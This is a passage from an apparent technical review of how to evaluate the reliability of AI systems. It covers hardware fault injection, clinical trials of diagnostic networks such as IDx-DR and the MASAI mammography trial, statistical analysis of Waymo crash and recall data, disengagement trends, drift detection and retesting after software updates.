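Tyagi and colleagues did a similar calculation for logic. They gave their accelerator a share of the 10 FIT proportional to its area, and all four versions exceeded that share. Duplicating two sensitive blocks and using sturdier registers in two others met the limit with 38% more area, whereas duplicating every circuit would have doubled the area.

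### Deciding which faults are dangerous

These rates depend on what the evaluator counts as a failure. Many studies count any fault that changes the network's top answer, because they can always compare it with the fault-free answer and don't need labeled data. TreeFI uses this rule. Tyagi and colleagues use it for image classifiers but warn that it may not suit other tasks.

Counting every changed output as a failure can include harmless faults. If a bit flip changes a retinal network's answer from "severe" to "moderate" damage, the patient still sees a specialist. A fault may even correct a wrong answer. A flip that hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car for only one frame is usually harmless too.

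Checking only whether a fault changes the predicted class can miss dangerous faults. The detector may still report "pedestrian" but place the person a metre to the side, outside the car's path. A test that counts frames instead of encounters will also understate the harm from a flipped bit in a weight that hides the same person in every frame.

*Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026) tests whether a network's output is still usable after a fault, which is closer to what a driver needs. Munir corrupted the weights of a network that detects objects, drivable road and lane lines, and judged usability with one rule that combined several measures, such as the shift in position and the number of objects detected. Lane lines were the most sensitive output, while confidence in detected objects was less affected. Corrupting a whole row of weights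 did much more damage than corrupting a single weight, so tests of single faults may understate the effect of a damaged circuit.

A usable output is only a proxy for a safe outcome. Shah and colleagues count a fault as a failure when it could lead the robot into a collision. For the car, the evaluator can inject faults during simulated crossings and check whether the car stops in time. For the reactor, engineers can inject faults on a hardware-in-the-loop rig and check whether the temperature stays within its limit. One wrong valve setting may have no effect within five seconds, but a flipped bit in a weight that keeps the valve slightly too far closed could overheat the vessel over an hour, even if no single command looks wrong.

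## Evaluating medical devices in clinical studies

Clinical studies test a network together with the people and equipment around it. A network that screens retinal photographs can fail a patient even when its hardware works, because a nurse couldn't get a clear photograph or the patient never went to the specialist. The studies measure how often the network is right about patients with and without the disease, and the largest also measure what happens to the patients. The evaluator has to run a frozen version of the network but doesn't need its weights. Most of the effort goes into recruiting patients and establishing a trusted diagnosis for each one, which can take years. The results apply to later patients only if those patients, the staff and the cameras resemble the ones in the study.

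### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the network flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the network clears. If a demand is a visit by a patient with the disease, the probability of failure on demand is 1 minus the sensitivity.

A patient who has just received a positive result wants to know something else, the chance that it is right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the prevalence $\pi$, the share of tested patients who have the disease:

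$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies a network with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 10,000 patients at each of two clinics.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 870 | 87 |
| Flagged by mistake | 900 | 990 |
| Positive results that are right | 49% | 8% |
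| Negative results that are right | 98.4% | 99.9% |

A manufacturer that tests its network in a specialist clinic and sells it to family doctors could report a positive predictive value (PPV) that is correct for the clinic but far too high for the family doctors' patients.

### Five kinds of study

Developers usually begin with stored images, which cost little, and move on to patients if the results are good.

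| Study | What it adds | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on held-out patients | Accuracy on stored images of patients who were not in the training data | Whether the accuracy holds at another hospital |
| External validation | Accuracy at hospitals or on equipment absent from training | What clinicians do with the output |
| Reader study | How clinicians' diagnoses change when they see the output | How they behave on a working day with real patients |
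| Prospective study | Accuracy on patients as they arrive, including those who are hard to photograph | Whether patients do better than they would without the network |
| Randomised trial | The difference that using the network makes to patients | Whether another health system would see the same difference |

A prospective study can run in silent mode, in which clinicians do not see the network's answers. *TRIAGE* (2026) explains that this can reveal distribution shift without affecting anyone's care. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) describes a three-month silent test of a system that finds drug side effects in clinical notes. The system did worse on the 884 new notes than in retrospective tests, partly because the way doctors wrote notes had changed.

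### Pneumonia networks at other hospitals

For a retrospective test, developers have to divide their data by patient instead of by image. Suppose a patient has four X-rays and the developers put a random 80% of all X-rays into the training set. If one of the four lands in the test set, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set, and the network may do well by recognising the patient's anatomy. Evaluators can detect this overlap by comparing patient identifiers across the two sets or, if there are none, by searching for near-identical images.

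Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, kept training and test patients separate and still got a misleading result. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health had an AUROC of 0.931 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on new patients from those two systems, but 0.815 on patients from the third, in Indiana.

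Most of that gap arose because the first figure was inflated. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH, so a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. When tested on one hospital at a time, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, neither better than its score in Indiana. Networks trained at a single hospital did lose accuracy elsewhere. For example, the one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH.

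Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always tell whether an X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department; the two used scanners from different makers.

To test whether networks exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues built training sets from Mount Sinai and the NIH that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. An evaluator can look for the same problem by scoring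 the model separately on each hospital and scanner, and by checking how well an image's source alone predicts the diagnosis.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Testing a network at one outside hospital also does not show that it works everywhere. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (2026) distinguishes validation at a later time, in a new place, on a new device and in a new population, and warns that passing one of these tests is no evidence about the others. A network may also get worse on only one kind of error. In *Finding Holes* (2026), a network that detects a dangerous growth pattern in prostate tissue had almost the same sensitivity at outside centres (0.90, compared with 0.92), but its specificity fell from 0.93 to 0.70. *ESR Essentials* (2025), guidance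 for European radiologists, recommends that hospitals test each product on their own images.

### Clinicians who defer to the network

In a reader study, several clinicians diagnose the same stored cases with and without the network's output. In a crossover design, every clinician does both, usually some weeks apart so that they forget the cases. *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* (Yun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used a randomised crossover design to evaluate a network that finds bleeding in brain scans.

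Reader studies can reveal automation bias, which *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) describes as clinicians deferring to the algorithm even when their own judgement would have been right. Average accuracy can hide this bias, as in this hypothetical study of 1,000 scans.

| | Correct on the 900 scans the network gets right | Correct on the 100 it gets wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 810 | 80 | 89.0% |
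| Clinician with the network | 873 | 50 | 92.3% |

The clinician improves overall but makes 50 mistakes instead of 20 on the scans that the network gets wrong. If the clinic relies on the clinician to catch the network's errors, the middle column is the relevant one. Researchers can measure the clinician's error rate on these scans more precisely by adding more of them to the study, or by showing clinicians some deliberately false outputs.

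Clinicians who know they are in a study may also be more careful than usual. A prospective evaluation at the University of Alabama at Birmingham used nearly 10,000 scans from 2021 to assess a commercial tool that flags brain scans for urgent reading. Radiologists detected bleeding less accurately with the tool, and their reports on scans with bleeding took longer on average, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

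### The 2018 trial of autonomous eye screening

Some devices give a diagnosis without any clinician reading the image. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices to test one such device, IDx-DR. Existing staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. The device's maker paid for the trial, but until it ended, a contractor kept the system locked and denied the maker access to the results.

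For the reference diagnosis, certified photographers took stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the device's images, and three readers at a specialist centre graded them by majority vote. Of the 819 patients with both a reference grade and a result from the device, 198 had disease that needed a specialist's attention. The device flagged 173 of them and cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%.

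The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The device could be missing nearly one in five patients with the disease, though it may still be better than the alternative. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of such disease.

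Excluding patients from the analysis can also change the result. Forty patients had no complete reference grade, and if the device had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The device rejected the photographs of another 33 patients, ten of whom had disease.

The trial found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but this is weak evidence about small groups. Only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian. If three of them had disease and the device flagged all three, an evaluator could be 95% confident only that its sensitivity in Asian patients was above 37%. Reporting the number of diseased patients in each group, with a confidence interval, shows this uncertainty more clearly than a significance test. Larger studies can find real differences between groups. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026),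 which covers 24,427 mammograms, reports a false-positive rate about twice as high for women who had had breast surgery or carried a biopsy clip.

### The same device in a German hospital

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested the device on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Only 63.4% received a result, compared with 96.1% in the US trial. Staff could not get pictures of 92 patients, and the software rejected those of another 228.

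Much of the difference probably comes from the procedure. The US staff could retake pictures and use eye drops to widen the pupils, and almost a quarter of patients needed the drops. In Germany, Hunfeld and colleagues allowed neither drops nor retakes after a rejection, to imitate a busy clinic with no eye doctor. In the US trial, 64.7% of patients had their pictures accepted on the first attempt, almost the same share as in the German study.

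Patients who most needed a result were less likely to get one. Staff failed to get pictures of 10.5% of all patients, compared with 37% of those with severe damage in the left eye and 32% of those with severe damage in the right. Many published figures leave out patients without usable images. For example, *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a review of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94%, but only among images good enough to grade. Evaluators should report results with and without the unusable images, and count each unusable image as a failure unless the clinic refers those patients to a specialist.

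When the device gave a result, its four-level grade matched an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of patients, was more severe in 41.0%, and was milder in 4.8%. Some of the more severe grades may reflect disease that the ophthalmologist missed, since only one examined each patient. However, ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs also gave milder grades than the device in 43.6% of cases.

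Patients can also fail to benefit from a network because of problems before it receives an image or after it gives a result. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) evaluates a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The tool found 21 of the 32 clots in the scans it analysed, but the hospital's system had not sent it 21% of the scans, which contained three more clots. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested a retinal network in a community health centre in India. It referred 64 patients, but the researchers could confirm that an ophthalmologist had seen only nine of them. Several of the others gave the harvest season as their reason for not going.

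The Indian study also shows why evaluators should recalculate published figures. It reports a sensitivity of 99.6% for retinal damage, but the network flagged only 124 eyes while human graders found damage in 189, so it detected at most 66% of the damaged eyes. The counts would fit if the study had swapped sensitivity and specificity, in which case the sensitivity was 64.7%.

### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

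An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, ten percentage points higher than in the US trial. Abràmoff and colleagues say one likely reason is the way the reference diagnosis was made. In the laboratory study, experts based it on the same photographs that the device graded, so disease that did not show in those photographs could not count as a miss.

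Even the trial's reference was imperfect. A separate scan of the retina's layers showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients. The expert readers found the swelling in only six of these patients' photographs, while the device flagged 16 of the 19 for referral. Experts also disagree with each other. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports agreement scores of 0.50 to 0.78 for six ophthalmologists, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

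Evaluators can expose this problem by having several experts grade the images separately and by giving a sample of patients a more sensitive test. The device may then look worse. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) notes that CT scans used as the reference for chest X-rays reveal growths that hardly show on the X-rays.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

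Accuracy studies cannot establish whether patients benefit, and few devices have been tested on patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports these counts for the United States.

The Swedish MASAI trial is the largest such test among the studies here. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

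*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a study whose main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. They include cancers that the screening missed, and counting them doesn't depend on an expert's reading of the original mammogram.

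| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that limit. The 12% cut in AusDoc's headline is the best estimate, but the interval is also consistent with no reduction. The reduction in work is clearer, since radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

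The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Most of the 76 extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman, and treating those does not benefit her. Later screening rounds could help to distinguish these harmless cancers from those that AI found early, because the cancers found early should be missing from the next round.

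The trial tested both a network and a way of organising screening, and other countries organise screening differently. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to save. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes a US study that compared mammograms read with an AI tool in 2024 and 2025 with mammograms from 2022 and 2023 and found no significant benefit. Because the women were not randomly assigned, changes in the patients or the radiologists between those years could have hidden a benefit.

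## Measuring failures after release

After a clinical trial ends, the product is used in other clinics, receives new software and stays in use for years. Field monitoring counts the failures during that period and divides the count by the amount of use. The evaluator needs good records of both but no access to the network's weights. Collecting the records takes little work if the product logs its own operation, but people are exposed to the failures while the evidence accumulates. The resulting rate applies to the software versions, places and users in the records.

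### From field reports to a rate

The evaluator first defines the event and its severity, then counts the events, $k$, and divides by the exposure, such as miles, patient visits or operating hours. When $k$ is small, chance has a large effect on the rate. Under the Poisson model, the exact 95% interval for the expected number of events runs from $\mu_L$ to $\mu_U$, where

$$\sum_{i=k}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\mu_L}\mu_L^{\,i}}{i!} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\mu_U}\mu_U^{\,i}}{i!} = 0.025$$

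If the true expected number of events were $\mu_L$, the chance of seeing $k$ or more events would be 2.5%. If it were $\mu_U$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer would be 2.5%.

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its mileage, which few of its competitors do. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US cities. The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

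| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The percentages imply that the top row is based on three Waymo crashes, and average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. For $k = 3$, the limits are 0.62 and 8.77 crashes, or 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles. If the human benchmark is exact, the reduction is between 85% and 99%, so three crashes are enough to establish a large difference.

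In some cities, Waymo has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison with human drivers. It lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Average drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance and, if crashes follow a Poisson process, would have none 15% of the time.

Deaths are also too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo does not report them separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), gives figures that imply one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles for human drivers in four of those cities. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved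 in two, the upper confidence limit would be 7.2, and the evaluator could not rule out that they were no safer than human drivers. At least one death is on record. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

### Reports without exposure

Waymo's cars were involved in 797 crashes reported to the federal government in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). This count would probably double if the fleet drove twice as far, so it doesn't measure the crash rate. It also includes very minor contacts. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians and riders, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Teoh and colleagues note that the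 US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, raised the damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date could come from the rule change alone.

The incidents and miles used to calculate an incident rate have to come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but it counts incidents from several jurisdictions and miles only from California. The number of incidents rose slightly over time while the rate fell slightly. The paper suggests that growing use, rather than growing risk, explains the rise in incidents. That may be right, but neither trend was statistically significant.

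An evaluator without mileage data can compare the mix of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort federal crash reports from all US operators into the categories used for human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind.

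These proportions don't measure how often the cars crash, and would be the same for a fleet that crashed ten times as often. Another limitation is that the operators, who have an interest in the reports, write the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified this from the text in only seven. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result.

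### Choosing a fair comparison

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police crash records for passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. For the injury row, it also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

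Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make an average fleet look 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes differently, by reading the descriptions of 977 incidents and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They rated about half of the incidents they kept as only "maybe" reportable. Over 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, they found 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%).

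In both analyses, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the results for San Francisco differ widely. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the rates in Teoh and colleagues' study imply a 76% reduction, and only 35% for police-reportable crashes of every severity. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in the city is 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. They used the whole urban area, which probably includes many quieter streets, and did not adjust for unreported injuries. In Austin they found a crash rate 3% higher for Waymo than for human drivers, but this is based on two crashes. The interval for Waymo's rate there runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 3.48.

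One objection to comparing injuries is that about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result, but the injury figure still includes empty cars, and the safety advantage of an occupied car may be smaller.

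Infobae also reports the criticism that new cars with expensive sensors are being compared with an average fleet that includes old ones, so the result may mostly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to an insurance study it worked on with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models and 92% fewer than all cars. If that holds up, the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept it as a description of how people drive, but say that beating it does not make a car "safe". A comparison with careful drivers would require data on how many miles they drive, which nobody records.

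Most of the evidence also depends on one company's willingness to publish. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the operator has both the most complete data and an interest in the result. Teoh and colleagues could judge the crash reports independently, but they had to take the mileage from Waymo because no national rule requires operators to report it.

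### Two recalls that the crash rate did not predict

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall figures can play down unusual failures. Two recalls in 2026 support him.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 cars capable of driverless operation. A test of the perception network alone would have counted this as a success, because the car detected the water.

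NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Six did so in Phoenix on two days in April, passing signs that said the ramp was closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its procedures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

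Waymo found the fault by reviewing events in which nobody was hurt. Counting crashes would not have revealed it in Phoenix, where federal data showed no crashes related to freeway construction, according to Tucson.com. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so it could not have revealed the fault in any city.

Even a fault that injures people could go unnoticed in the average crash rate. As an invented example, suppose a car meets a deeply flooded high-speed road once in 10 million miles, and half of those encounters end in a serious injury. That adds 0.05 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo's total would rise to about 0.06, still less than a third of the human benchmark, even though the car would be failing in half of these encounters. Every car runs much the same software, so the next flood would put the whole local fleet at risk at once. Evaluators therefore need to review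 individual events by type, including near misses, as well as the overall rate.

### Why falling disengagement counts do not demonstrate safety

A disengagement occurs when a test car leaves autonomous mode and its human driver takes over. California required companies to report these events along with their test mileage, and the figures became a popular way to rank the companies. Lin and colleagues note that the state's motor vehicle department did not intend the figures to be used this way. The reports also left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and California has since changed what it requires.

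A falling disengagement rate per mile can come from easier driving. Suppose a car disengages once per 1,000 miles in the city and once per 20,000 on motorways. If the company moves from 80% city driving to 20%, the overall rate falls from 0.81 to 0.24 per 1,000 miles, a drop of about 70% with no change to the software.

The number of disengagements also depends on the driver. A company that tells its test drivers to intervene later will report fewer disengagements and run more risk. A driver who fails to notice that the car has missed a pedestrian doesn't intervene at all, so the most dangerous kind of error may not be counted.

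### Repeated events and overdispersion

Disengagements are still useful for showing how to analyse failures that happen repeatedly to the same machine. Statisticians call such records recurrent-event data. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, collected several public datasets of this kind. A common model gives each vehicle $i$ an event rate that can change over time:

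$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is how much the vehicle is driving at time $t$, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the rate of events per mile. If $\lambda_0$ falls, the system is becoming more reliable by this measure.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, applied a simpler version to California disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. They added up each company's events by month and assumed that the number in month $t$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean

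$$\mu_{mt} = x_{mt}\,e^{\alpha_m + \beta_m t}$$

where $x_{mt}$ is company $m$'s mileage. The slope $\beta_m$ measures the trend, so a value of −0.07 means that events per mile fall by about 7% a month.

A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. Real events often vary more than that, which is called overdispersion. The freeway incidents are an extreme example, since all 13 happened on three days. Pan and colleagues measure overdispersion with

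$$\phi = \frac{1}{\text{degrees of freedom}} \sum_t \frac{(y_t-\hat{\mu}_t)^2}{\hat{\mu}_t}$$

where $y_t$ is the observed count and $\hat{\mu}_t$ the count that the model predicts. A value near 1 fits the Poisson model. If $\phi$ is larger, they multiply the standard error of the slope by $\sqrt{\phi}$.

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | $\phi$ | Monthly change per mile | Slope and corrected standard error |
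|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −0.021 ± 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −0.072 ± 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −0.146 ± 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | +0.008 ± 0.023 |

Waymo had the most events and the lowest rate. With the ordinary standard error of 0.011, its decline is almost two standard errors from zero and looks like weak evidence of progress. With the corrected standard error, the decline is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and Pan and colleagues would keep monitoring before reporting any improvement. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the correction.

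The correction widens the interval without explaining the extra variation, which could come from changes in the routes or the fleet. Adding up events by company also hides differences between vehicles. Even a well-established decline in disengagements per mile is subject to all the objections above.

Failures in one part of a system can also trigger failures in another. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation study of a car's perception modules in which each module's error rate has two parts, one for its own errors and one that rises after errors in other modules. This model fitted better than one that treated the modules as independent. An evaluator who counts a chain of triggered errors as separate failures will overestimate how much evidence there is.

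### Medical failures that nobody reports

A crash is easy to notice, but when the retinal network wrongly clears a photograph and the patient later loses their sight, few people will connect the two. Reports to the manufacturer or regulator therefore cover a small and unknown share of the failures, and they usually don't include the number of patients examined.

Suppose clinics use the network for 100,000 patient visits a year, 5% of the patients have disease that needs treatment, and the network misses 13% of those who do. It then misses 650 patients a year. If doctors report one in a hundred of these misses, the manufacturer receives six or seven reports. It would receive the same number if the network missed only 65 patients and doctors reported one in ten.

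Recall counts have a similar weakness. A manufacturer that looks hard for faults may recall its product more often than one that doesn't, and a single recall may be for a mislabelled box or for a network that misses tumours. Reports and recalls are useful for discovering what can go wrong, and a cluster of similar reports deserves investigation even when nobody can calculate a failure rate.

To estimate the rate, the clinics can re-examine a random sample of patients whom the network cleared. With a specificity of 90%, the network in the example clears about 86,000 people a year. If specialists re-examine 2,000 of them and find 15 with disease, the Poisson interval for that count is 8.4 to 24.7, which scales to between 360 and 1,070 missed patients a year. Re-examination takes far more work than waiting for reports, but it provides a known denominator and doesn't depend on anyone noticing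 the harm.

### Drift in a chemical plant

The reactor controller may run for years without a dangerous failure, and the laboratory may take days to show that a batch was outside its limits. Meanwhile, engineers can watch for signs that conditions differ from those in the tests. Predicting the temperature that should follow each command and monitoring the difference between the prediction and the reading is better than monitoring the inputs alone. As deposits build up in the vessel, the same valve setting may remove less heat while the sensors show the usual temperatures.

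A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small differences in one direction. Let $z_t$ be the difference at time $t$, divided by its normal standard deviation:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

The alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds 5. A single reading 1.5 standard deviations too high is not unusual, but six in a row would raise the sum from 0 to 6. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a lasting shift of one standard deviation triggers an alarm after about 10 readings on average, and false alarms occur about once every 930 readings. With hourly readings, the delay is about 10 hours and a false alarm occurs every five or six weeks.

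Readings taken every five seconds are far from independent because a small disturbance affects many in a row, so false alarms would be much more common than the calculation predicts. Pan and colleagues warn about this dependence and describe an approach that builds and calibrates a score before applying a sequential test. Engineers can calibrate the alarm on months of data from normal operation and choose its threshold by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a delay.

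A drift detector may raise an alarm over a harmless change, and it will not detect errors the controller makes under conditions that were present from the start. The plant should therefore also record how often the backup controller takes over and how close each batch comes to its temperature limit. Takeovers and near misses are much more frequent than dangerous failures, and the laboratory results can later show which of them mattered.

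### What an update does to earlier evidence

A software update can make a system's earlier safety record a poor guide to its current behaviour, as Waymo's recall over school buses shows. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covers only software from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Earlier releases apparently did not have the fault, so good behaviour around school buses before August was no evidence of how the cars would behave in September.

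Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many releases. The company defends combining them on the grounds that dividing the miles would leave too few for each release, and says it assesses every new release separately before deployment. The combined rate is a fair measure of the programme so far, but much weaker evidence about the latest release.

Crash data arrive too slowly to fill that gap. At Waymo's average crash rates, cars running a new release would be expected to have about 0.55 serious crashes in 50 million miles. If the update tripled that rate, there would still be an even chance of seeing no more than one, a result that would also be common with the old software. Injury crashes are more informative because about 34 would be expected over the same distance, and a rise to 50 would usually be noticeable.

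Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change, retesting whatever it affects, and treating retraining as a repair, with failure rates compared before and after to confirm that it worked. The hard part is deciding what a change affects. If a new rule lowers the car's speed limit on wet roads, testers may only need to repeat the wet-road tests and check that cars behind can cope with the slower traffic. Retraining the pedestrian detector can change every weight, so testers can't safely assume that any kind of encounter is unaffected.

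Retesting can take less work than the first test. Suppose the old detector failed on 100 of 100,000 recorded encounters drawn at random from use. The maker runs the new version on the same recordings, and specialists check only the recordings on which the two versions' outputs differ. If the new version corrects 30 failures and introduces 12, it fails on 82. The 12 new failures need examining even though the total has fallen, because they may have a common cause, like the school buses.

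This shortcut works only if the developers did not use those recordings to retrain the network. It also tests only the detector. A recorded pedestrian can't react when the new version makes the car brake earlier, so the maker still has to repeat a sample of simulated and track scenarios with the whole car. If the update changes where the car may drive, as when Waymo's cars began using freeways without a driver, the old recordings contain no encounters from the new roads, so the maker has to collect new recordings there.

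## Combining the evidence into a case that a regulator can judge

By the time the pedestrian detector is ready for sale, its maker has test logs, simulations, proofs, fault-injection results and perhaps field records from an earlier version. Someone outside the company has to decide whether this evidence justifies putting the car on public roads. The maker usually presents it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

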